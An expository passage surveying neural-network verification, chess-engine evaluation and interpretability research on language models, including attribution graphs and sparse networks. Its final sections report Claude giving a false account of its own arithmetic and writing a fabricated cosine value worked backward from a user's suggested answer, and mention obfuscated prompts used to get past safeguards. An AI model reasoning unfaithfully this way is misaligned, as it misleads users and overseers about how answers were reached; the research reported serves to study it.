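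The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produced it. Two people had an AI system, Claude Code, write the second-placed tool, vibecheck, over two months. If one tool claims that a property holds and another claims that it fails, the organisers accept the failure only if the second tool supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. The organisers discourage carelessness by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and giving 10 for a right one. As a better safeguard, Katz and colleagues had suggested that verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check.

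Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the network runs on a computer that rounds them. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its results are therefore not strictly guaranteed. Before 2026, the competition allowed a small tolerance when it checked counterexamples, so two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rule but say that borderline cases can still depend on how the computer does its arithmetic.

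### What nobody can specify

People could state properties for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can write down inequalities between pixel values that hold exactly when a picture shows a cat. For image networks, researchers therefore often prove robustness, meaning that small changes to a given picture leave the answer unchanged. Robustness is useful, but it does not show that the answers are correct, since a network that labelled every picture "frog" would also be robust.

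The language for stating properties can also be a limit. Until a new format came out in 2026, the competition's standard format had no direct way to describe a property that involves running the same network twice, such as a rule that moving an intruder closer never improves the score for "clear of conflict".

Katz and colleagues did not prove the most important property, that an aircraft following the network's advice will not collide. Whether it collides also depends on how aircraft turn and what the intruder does. They suggest combining their method with others' work identifying regions from which collisions cannot happen.

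### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation's existing software standards call for developers to trace each requirement to the code that meets it. A network's weights don't correspond to requirements in this way. The European Union's aviation safety agency acknowledges in a paper for a conference of regulators that the behaviour of a learned component may be hard to describe fully through requirements (EASA, 2026).

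EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the risk, but not for a full explanation of the network or a formal proof. An applicant should state the component's purpose and operating conditions, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the component on both ordinary and unusual cases. Someone must also monitor it in service for declining performance. Explanations should suit the people who need them, and the pilot or controller must have a role they can realistically carry out.

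These rules are still being written. EASA published its first detailed proposal in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) for later. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on guidelines for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) listed a target publication date of June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the end of December.

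For networks like those of ACAS Xu, the requirement for representative data would be unusually easy to meet in one respect, because the table can supply any number of examples. But the table can be wrong if its model is wrong. A network trained to copy the 2012 ACAS X table would have learned to give the same excessive alerts near parallel runways, and a proof that the copy was accurate would not have revealed the fault.

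## Chess evaluation before and after it was learned

The designers of ACAS X could list advice for every situation in a table because their model had only about 10 million situations. Chess has far too many positions for that, so a chess program, or engine, uses a search to try out moves and replies, and an evaluation to score the positions where the search stops.

Suppose an engine playing White has two moves to choose from and looks no further than Black's reply. It scores positions in pawns, and positive scores favor White. After the first move, Black has two replies, which lead to positions scored +0.3 and +0.1. The engine assumes Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so the move is worth +0.1. After the second move, the first reply it checks leads to a position scored −0.9. The second move can therefore be worth at most −0.9, so the engine can ignore Black's other replies.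 Real engines look many moves ahead, and this shortcut, called alpha-beta search, lets them skip most of the positions they would otherwise evaluate.

Programmers still write the search by hand. They used to write the evaluation by hand too, but in the strongest engines it is now a neural network. Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop, has had both kinds of evaluation, and for a few years users could switch between them.

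### Thirteen named terms

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, describe Stockfish's old evaluation as the sum of 13 terms, each for something that chess players talk about. "Material" adds up the values of the pieces. "Mobility" counts the safe squares a piece can move to, and "pawns" deducts points for weaknesses such as a pawn with no neighbours to defend it. In this invented position, White has given up a pawn to attack the black king:

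| Term | Score for White, in pawns |
|---|---|
| Material | −1.00 |
| King safety | +0.70 |
| Mobility | +0.35 |
| Threats | +0.25 |
| Space | +0.10 |
| Passed pawns | −0.15 |
| The other seven terms | 0.00 |
| Total | +0.25 |

A player can see from the list that White's attack and active pieces slightly outweigh the missing pawn. Each term has one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blends them according to how much material is left. If king safety is worth +0.90 in the middlegame and +0.10 in the endgame, and the position counts as three-quarters middlegame, it contributes ¾ × 0.90 + ¼ × 0.10 = +0.70.

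All 13 terms have the same weight in the sum, and developers adjusted the numbers inside them, such as the penalty for an isolated pawn. According to a Stockfish announcement from August 2020, experts wrote the concepts by hand, then tested and tuned them with Fishtest, a system that plays different versions of the engine against each other. Chess knowledge therefore explains why the evaluation penalised isolated pawns, but the exact penalty was chosen because it won games, so in that respect the hand-written evaluation was already partly learned.

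### The network that replaced the terms

On 6 August 2020 the developers added a neural network called NNUE (the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse). The design came from engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs describe where the pieces stand in relation to the kings. *Chess AI* (2021) gives the example of an input that is 1 when Black's king is on g8 and a particular piece is on d8, and 0 otherwise. No input represents mobility or king safety. A typical move changes only a few inputs, so the engine can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. Even so, the network took about twice as long to run as the old evaluation.

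The developers used Stockfish's old evaluation to train its replacement. Using it, they had Stockfish search millions of positions to a moderate depth, then trained the network to predict the resulting scores. A network that does this well can immediately give roughly the score that the old evaluation would reach only after looking several moves ahead. It can therefore be more useful than the program it learned from, whereas an ACAS Xu network could at best copy its table perfectly.

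Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In one early test, Stockfish with the network won 24,193 games against the version without it, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, which is a score of 63%, or a lead of 93 Elo points. The project's documentation later put the gap at about 250 points, which corresponds to a score of 81%. The developers deleted the old evaluation from the code in August 2023. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it, so users could no longer switch the network off.

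*PAWN* (2026) gives a rating of 3692 for Stockfish 18 and an estimated 2747 for the original version. By the rating formula, the original would score less than half a point in 100 games against Stockfish 18. Years of work on the search account for part of this gap.

Users lost the list of terms. Pálsson and Björnsson note that a network may favour one side when even an expert can't see why, and that the engine has no simple way to explain its preference. One player complained on a chess forum that people trusted engines for analysis merely because engines could beat them, and wanted developers to care about what an engine can teach as well as its rating. But the list didn't always explain a move. An engine chooses a move because of the scores of positions many moves later, so the terms for the position on the board might have little to do with the choice. To find the reason, a player had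 to follow the line of play the engine expected, and players can still do that.

### Reading AlphaZero with Stockfish's terms

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network gives every legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to decide which lines to explore. AlphaZero was not trained on human games, so any human concept in its network is there because it helped the program to play.

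In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero. They needed concepts that a computer could calculate for any position, and took many from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, an old version of the chess engine. They added 116 of their own, such as whether one piece is attacking two others at once. The paper therefore described a learned evaluation partly in terms that Stockfish's developers were about to abandon.

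To search for a concept, the researchers trained a probe, which is a small model that tries to read the concept from the activity in one layer of the network. It adds up weighted numbers, as Graham's spam filter does:

estimate of the concept = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here the z's are the activity of the units and the w's are weights fitted to examples. A layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 units, and the fitting pushed most of the weights to zero so that each probe relied on only a few. For Stockfish's terms, the researchers used 100,000 positions from human games to fit each probe and another 30,000 to test it. They graded the results by

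r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

The probe for Stockfish 8's total score reached an r² above 0.75 in the tenth of 20 layers. Other probes detected fairly reliably whether a player could capture the enemy queen or was threatening checkmate. For many concepts, a probe trained on the network's activity did better than one trained on the raw board, so the network had made the information easier to read.

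Some of the probe's largest errors also revealed a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues picked out the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the estimate was much better for White than the actual score, and in all 12 White could take the black queen. Stockfish's search follows a series of captures to the end before it evaluates anything, so its evaluation doesn't have to account for a queen that is about to be taken. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the threat.

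### What a probe can and cannot show

Because the board contains all the information about a position, a sufficiently powerful probe could compute a checkmate threat on its own, whatever the network had learned. Researchers therefore keep probes simple. When a simple probe succeeds, it shows that the layer it reads contains the information in an easily readable form.

A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. Many of the concepts that probes could not detect concerned pawns. The network may not represent these concepts, or it may spread the information over more units than the probe was allowed to use. Probes detected threats and material imbalance best in early layers and much less well in later ones, perhaps because the network had already used the information. Someone who probed only the last layer might have wrongly concluded that the network never represented threats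 or material imbalance.

A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the concept, because the probe may have detected something that merely accompanies it, as brightness accompanied the switching of transistors in the video game processor. An intervention could settle this, but it is hard to change one chess concept without changing another. Suppose that a white rook attacks Black's queen, which stands between the rook and Black's king. Moving the queen off that line takes it out of the rook's reach but leaves the king in check. Researchers can instead alter the network's activity directly, but this may create a state that no real position would produce.

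Pálsson and Björnsson applied the same tools to Stockfish's own network. They also fitted a simple sum of chess concepts to its scores, and the resulting piece values were close to those in chess books. The network could detect certain threats without any search, which helps to explain why it is stronger than the evaluation it replaced. In a later paper, Pálsson and Björnsson compared several probe designs because other researchers had questioned the method's reliability. Pálsson (2024) reports in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* that how well a probe can read a concept is only a moderate guide to how much the concept matters to the network's output.

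### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ones that people did not have. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. The stronger version probably learned something relevant late in training.
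2. Run the search on each position, and record the line of play it chooses and some of the lines it rejects.
3. Find a set of weights, as many of them zero as possible, that gives a higher total for the network's activity along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. This set of weights is the candidate concept.
4. Test whether a network can learn the concept. Train an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that fit it, then check whether the student agrees with the final version more often on new positions of the same kind.
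5. Discard the concept if patterns from human games describe it as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

The fourth step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fifth removed 27.1% of those left.

Four leading grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts without being told what they were. Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and then solved new puzzles.

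| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47% correct, counting AlphaZero's move as the correct answer. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small, because the usual calculation across 13 such results gives at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, chance would not easily explain the gain.

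It is less clear what the grandmasters learned, because this study, unlike the trials of learned logic programs, had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues accept that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. They think the second is less likely because these players search for unusual ideas all the time. They present the study only as a proof of concept.

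In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it to g5 and retreats to e3 only after Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works because the pawn move to h6 has left Black's king exposed. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice.

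Schut and colleagues admit that the link between the two puzzles is perhaps not obvious. Their best description of the concept is using weaknesses in the opponent's position to achieve longer-term aims, which could describe a great deal of good chess. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. People may therefore have learned to predict some of AlphaZero's moves without anyone, including the researchers, being able to state the idea behind them.

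### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed the engine's search and studied only the network that proposes moves. The network alone is rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It might play this well by recognising moves that usually work, or by calculating the moves that could follow.

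In one of their puzzles, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, its numbers for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although nothing moves to h4 until two turns later. (Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's is the third.)

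The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. They altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker version's. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced its numbers for one square with those from the altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this to the third move's destination reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The most important other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, would on average have taken it down only to 37%.

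They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, would cut a 50% probability to below 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also read the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. The probe alone doesn't show whether the network used that information, but the interventions make it likely that it did.

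Jenner and colleagues tested Leela on puzzles that seemed to require looking ahead, and they do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, Black's reply captures on the square where White has just moved. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found that the behaviour varies a lot with the position. In some positions, the network processed information about the board up to seven moves ahead. It also processed more than one line of play.

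### Correct moves that do not reach the output

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the same network would choose at each layer if the later layers added nothing. The moves improve with depth, from a rating of 351 at the input to 2268 at the output. But in some puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move and the network's final choice was a different move. Using nearly the same criteria as Jenner's group, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In nearly half of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line ended in checkmate.

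Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these positions and found the same signs of look-ahead, only somewhat weaker. The third move's destination still mattered, and so did the single number in the attention head. The network has a second output that predicts who will win, and in 97% of forgotten puzzles it gave the side to move better chances after the correct move than after the one the network chose.

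The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. This suggested that the network had learned to prefer safe play. To measure this preference, the researchers used Stockfish 8's terms to calculate how the moves favoured at each layer would change each side's king safety and threats. They found that the late layers increasingly favoured safety.

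They then altered the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that the original had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles in this set that no layer had previously got right, so the change must do more than recover answers the network had already found. Sandmann and colleagues can't yet explain how the network produces its bias towards safety, and they tested the change on only one network.

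Positions like these were probably too rare in training to correct a habit that works in ordinary games. The training goal does not seem to be the cause. Leela's network learns to match the choices of its own search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, 93% of its effort went to the correct move.

In thousands of puzzles, Leela's look-ahead finds a short checkmate but Leela plays a different move. Someone who knew only the evidence for look-ahead might have expected Leela to play the checkmate. Jenner and colleagues could not have discovered these failures from their data, because they had kept only puzzles that Leela solved, a sensible choice since the correct line might not be represented in the others. They found a procedure in the network and showed that it affects the output. Predicting the move also requires knowing what else affects the output and which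 influence is stronger in a given position.

A developer could try to repair the fault by taking the move from the second-last layer. With the search switched back on, the forgotten puzzles then take less computation to solve, but the final layer helps on the puzzles that the network already gets right. Given enough time, the complete engine finds the forgotten moves anyway, because its hand-written search tries them and calculates that they win.

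## Tracing computations in large language models

The researchers who found look-ahead in Leela's chess network knew where to search because the network has a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. A large language model's structure gives researchers no similar guide. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Its training text covers almost everything people write about, and nobody assigns any part of the network to cities, arithmetic or rhyme.

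Examining the network one unit, or neuron, at a time also explains little. Amodei recalls that when he and his colleagues at Anthropic turned to language models in 2021, a few neurons responded to a recognisable word or idea, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture. The likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts.

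Suppose a network has to store three concepts in two numbers. It could use these patterns:

| Concept | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Violin | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit detects "tax" by multiplying the two stored numbers by the corresponding numbers in the tax row and adding the results. If the text is only about tax, this gives 1, while the other rows give −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative scores into zero, leaving only the score for tax. If dogs and tax both come up, each scores 0.5, so both can still be detected. If all three concepts come up, the patterns cancel to zero and the information is lost. The scheme works because most concepts rarely occur together. But someone who looked only at the second number would see it rise for tax and fall for violins, and could not match it to a single concept.

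### Sparse dictionaries

To undo the mixing, researchers train a second network, called a sparse dictionary, on the activity of the first. It has far more units than the layer it describes, and each unit is a candidate feature. Its training minimises

error in reproducing the activity + λ × penalty for active features

The penalty makes the dictionary describe each token with only a few features, and a larger λ means fewer features but a less accurate copy. No one specifies the concepts in advance. According to Amodei, one dictionary yielded over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and features found this way include one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so most have yet to be found.

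Such a dictionary shows what a layer represents but not how the layer computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored a variant called the transcoder, which learns to produce a layer's output from its input using features of which only a few are active at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea so that a feature takes the network's activity at one layer as input and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. They trained a transcoder of this type, with 30 million features, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. On average, about 235 features are active per token, and the reconstruction error is 21.7%.

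### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt led to one output token. The researchers build it in four steps:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record which features are active.
2. They add "error nodes", which hold whatever the features failed to reproduce, so that the copy's output exactly matches the model's.
3. They fix the attention pattern (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at the values from that run. With these fixed, features affect one another by simple addition.
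4. They calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one, discard the weak contributions, and group similar features by hand.

An earlier feature's contribution to a later one is its strength times the weight of the connection between them. In a made-up example, a "Texas" feature with strength 2 and a connection weight of 0.6 adds 1.2 to a later "say Austin" feature, and a "capital" feature with strength 1.5 and a connection weight of 0.4 adds 0.6. If "say Austin" becomes active above 1.5, the total of 1.8 activates it, but neither contribution would be enough alone.

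In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study how Claude completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude could have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps, and the graph showed both. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin", while a weaker shortcut led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the model itself and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

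Other groups can use the method too. Neuronpedia presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. *ADAG* (2026) automatically labels and groups features, which Lindsey and colleagues did by hand, and reports very similar two-step circuitry in the open model Llama 3.1 8B.

In one example, Claude reads about a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Asked to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about, it chooses visual disturbances. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (September 2026), a philosophy paper, concludes from the graph that the model connects the symptoms through a diagnosis rather than superficially associating words. When researchers suppressed the features for the leading diagnosis, Claude's first choice became decreased appetite,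 which fits its second diagnosis. A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY and get the rule, whereas specialists had to reconstruct Claude's reason with a second network, and this was an easy case with textbook symptoms.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is a better test of the method, because everyone agrees on how a person would program it. The schoolbook algorithm for two-digit numbers takes a few lines of Python:

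```
def add(a, b):
    ones = a % 10 + b % 10
    carry = ones // 10
    tens = a // 10 + b // 10 + carry
    return 10 * tens + ones % 10
```

To add 36 and 59, the program adds the ones to get 15, carries the 1, and adds the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9) to get 95.

In Claude's graph for 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found two paths and no carrying. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to rough quantities, such as "something near 36 plus something near 60", and lead to "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. It has a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this activates features for sums that end in 5. The two paths combine near the output to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

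The estimate therefore makes the carry unnecessary. In the schoolbook method, the ones affect the tens digit only through the carry. Claude's estimate already includes both numbers in full, and it can be off by up to 4 without changing which number ending in 5 is nearest.

The researchers could also explain why the network needs the intermediate "6 and 9" feature. A feature is active when its total exceeds a threshold, and that total is one amount for the first number plus another for the second. A single feature that recognised sums of 5 directly would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The totals for the first two problems use the same four amounts as the totals for the other two, so if both of the first pair exceed the threshold, at least one of the second pair must as well. Recognising a sum therefore takes at least two steps, and the features for pairs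 of digits are the first. This is one of the few cases where researchers have explained why a language model needs a step, as well as finding the step.

The same feature is also active in text that isn't about arithmetic. In a list of academic references, for example, it is active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 = 18.

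It is unclear whether Claude's method is related to the one in the small modular addition networks, which turned numbers into angles. Ameisen and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found evidence of a similar method in other language models. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features may show high- and low-precision versions of the same calculation, but some of the important features, such as those for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit a description in terms of waves.

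### What the interventions confirmed

A graph describes the copy, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the model and test it by changing the model. For 36 + 59, they reversed the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for the last digit of either number shut down the whole last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. Reversing the rough-size features did the opposite. This suggests the two paths are largely separate in the model, as they are in the copy.

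Ameisen and colleagues could predict which part of the answer would go wrong, but only sometimes what it would become. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, Claude answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, for 6 plus 6, but Claude answered 91. They advise against reading much into the individual numbers.

In another test, Claude followed a line of poetry ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. To see whether such features affect how the line ends, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. They found signs that Claude had planned the rhyme in only about half the poems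 they examined. In the rest, Claude may not have planned, or the dictionary may have had no feature for the word.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs cover a small fraction of what the model did. When features replaced the original computation in an 18-layer research model, with no error nodes to correct them, the most likely next token matched the original model's only half the time. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

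The graphs sometimes leave out the most interesting part of a computation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later has "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, because the method takes the attention pattern as given. The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows that Claude answered B because option B had been marked as correct inside the network, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year.

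Tracing fails in a different way on unusual input. Claude refused a request, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, to write password-stealing software. Nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace what had caused the refusal. This is a problem for safety work because people trying to get past a model's safeguards have good reason to use unusual input.

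The labels on features can also be wrong. For addition, the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and they found that they had mislabelled several when relying only on examples of text. For instance, they had thought the "6 and 9" feature meant "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 usually came next. No such complete check exists for a feature labelled "harmful request", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their labels for such subjects are much worse. McDermott's warning about names that beg the question applies here too, except that the person choosing the name didn't write the program.

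Even a copy with no errors might compute its answers differently from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* took the kind of transcoder Anthropic used and tested it on a toy network with a known design. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. The penalty on active features can encourage this, because a feature that writes directly to every later layer can replace a whole chain, and each of the chain's intermediate features would have added to the penalty. The paper offers only preliminary evidence that the same thing happens in real language models. If it does, a graph may show fewer steps than the model takes. That would not cast much doubt on the Dallas result, because replacing Texas with California changed the answer in the model itself.

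### Networks trained to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid superposition during training, so that they wouldn't need a second network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

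They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they pruned each network to the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. Freezing everything outside a circuit at its average value preserved performance on the task, while removing the circuit severely reduced performance.

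One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it follows much the same procedure a programmer might have written. An early layer produces two signals. The first is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

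The circuit for nested lists is more revealing because it contains a design mistake. A programmer would decide between one closing bracket and two by adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The network's circuit, which has 7 nodes and 4 connections, instead averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough.

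Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.10 and two give 0.20, so the network gets both cases right. In a nested list of 40 tokens, two opening brackets average only 0.05, and the network closes the list as though it were flat. A stray bracket in an earlier comment can make the network close a flat list as though it were nested, since two opening brackets in 12 tokens average 0.17. These figures are invented, but Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of failure from the circuit and found them in the full network. Very long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability.

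That is a success by the standard of predicting behaviour on new inputs, and it came from reading the mechanism. But the group examined only three tasks in this detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the group does not expect such networks ever to be as efficient. This is a much larger sacrifice for readability than on tables of data, where a readable model loses two or three points of accuracy.

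The group has also begun to train a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with a learned translation between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

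In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied how much of a sparse network can be understood without choosing a task first. They examined one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, found the places in a body of text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function describing those places. They then tested the function on new text.

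Suppose removing a weight raises the network's error by 10 units. If restoring it only where the function applies leaves the error 2 units too high, the function accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the error 9 units too high, those places account for only 10%. A function passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the other places for at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half the text. The shares of nonzero weights with a description that reliably passed were:

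| Network | Weights reliably described |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse network | 15.0% |
| Another sparse network, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| An ordinary network trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary network | 0.4% |

Sparsity helps, but 85% of the surviving weights in OpenAI's network still have no reliable description. The descriptions of the rest cover only when a weight matters, such as in text after the word "shouted", and not what it does there.

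### Can the model simply explain itself?

Asking a language model how it reached an answer may not reveal the computation it used. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation showed the same estimate and last-digit paths as before, with no carrying.

The reply is a correct proof that 36 + 59 is 95, so it justifies the answer, but it is a false account of what Claude computed. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, while training adjusted the weights that do the adding without producing any description of the method they use. Unlike MYCIN's replies, Claude's has no direct connection to the computation it is supposed to describe,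 and is closer to the hesitant reasons that doctors gave Clancey.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and those steps can affect the result because the model reads its own text as it writes. Lindsey and colleagues found that this reasoning is sometimes faithful to the model's actual computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 64 as one step of a problem, it computed 8 and used that value, even when the user suggested a final answer that implied a different one.

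On a harder problem, however, Claude was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph shows that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. The true cosine is about 0.76 (taking the number as radians), so 0.8 alone would not have aroused suspicion. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's written working changed to arrive at the new one. Users can run the same test without access to the network's internals.

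These examples show that a model's written reasoning can look sound at every step and still leave out the cause of the answer. They are a few chosen cases from a 2024 model, so they don't show how often written reasoning misleads.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, examines which parts of a model's internal activity the model can put into words. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much a pattern of internal activity affects what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts. The paper calls the resulting set of patterns the J-space. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the lens as identifying the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize".

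According to Anthropic, Claude can use a concept in the J-space in many ways. Once "France" is active there, Claude can identify the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions. Fluent grammar and the recall of simple facts hardly depend on the J-space.

If that is right, much of what a model does happens outside the part it can readily report, and asking it better questions will not reveal that activity. The two paths for addition may be an example, though the 2025 experiments used different tools and didn't test this. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness. Anthropic invited two of the theory's originators to comment, and their commentary is *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026).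 According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, the result doesn't show whether Claude has experiences. For faithfulness, it matters more that researchers now have a second way to check a model's words against its internal activity.

### How much of the model should anyone try to explain?

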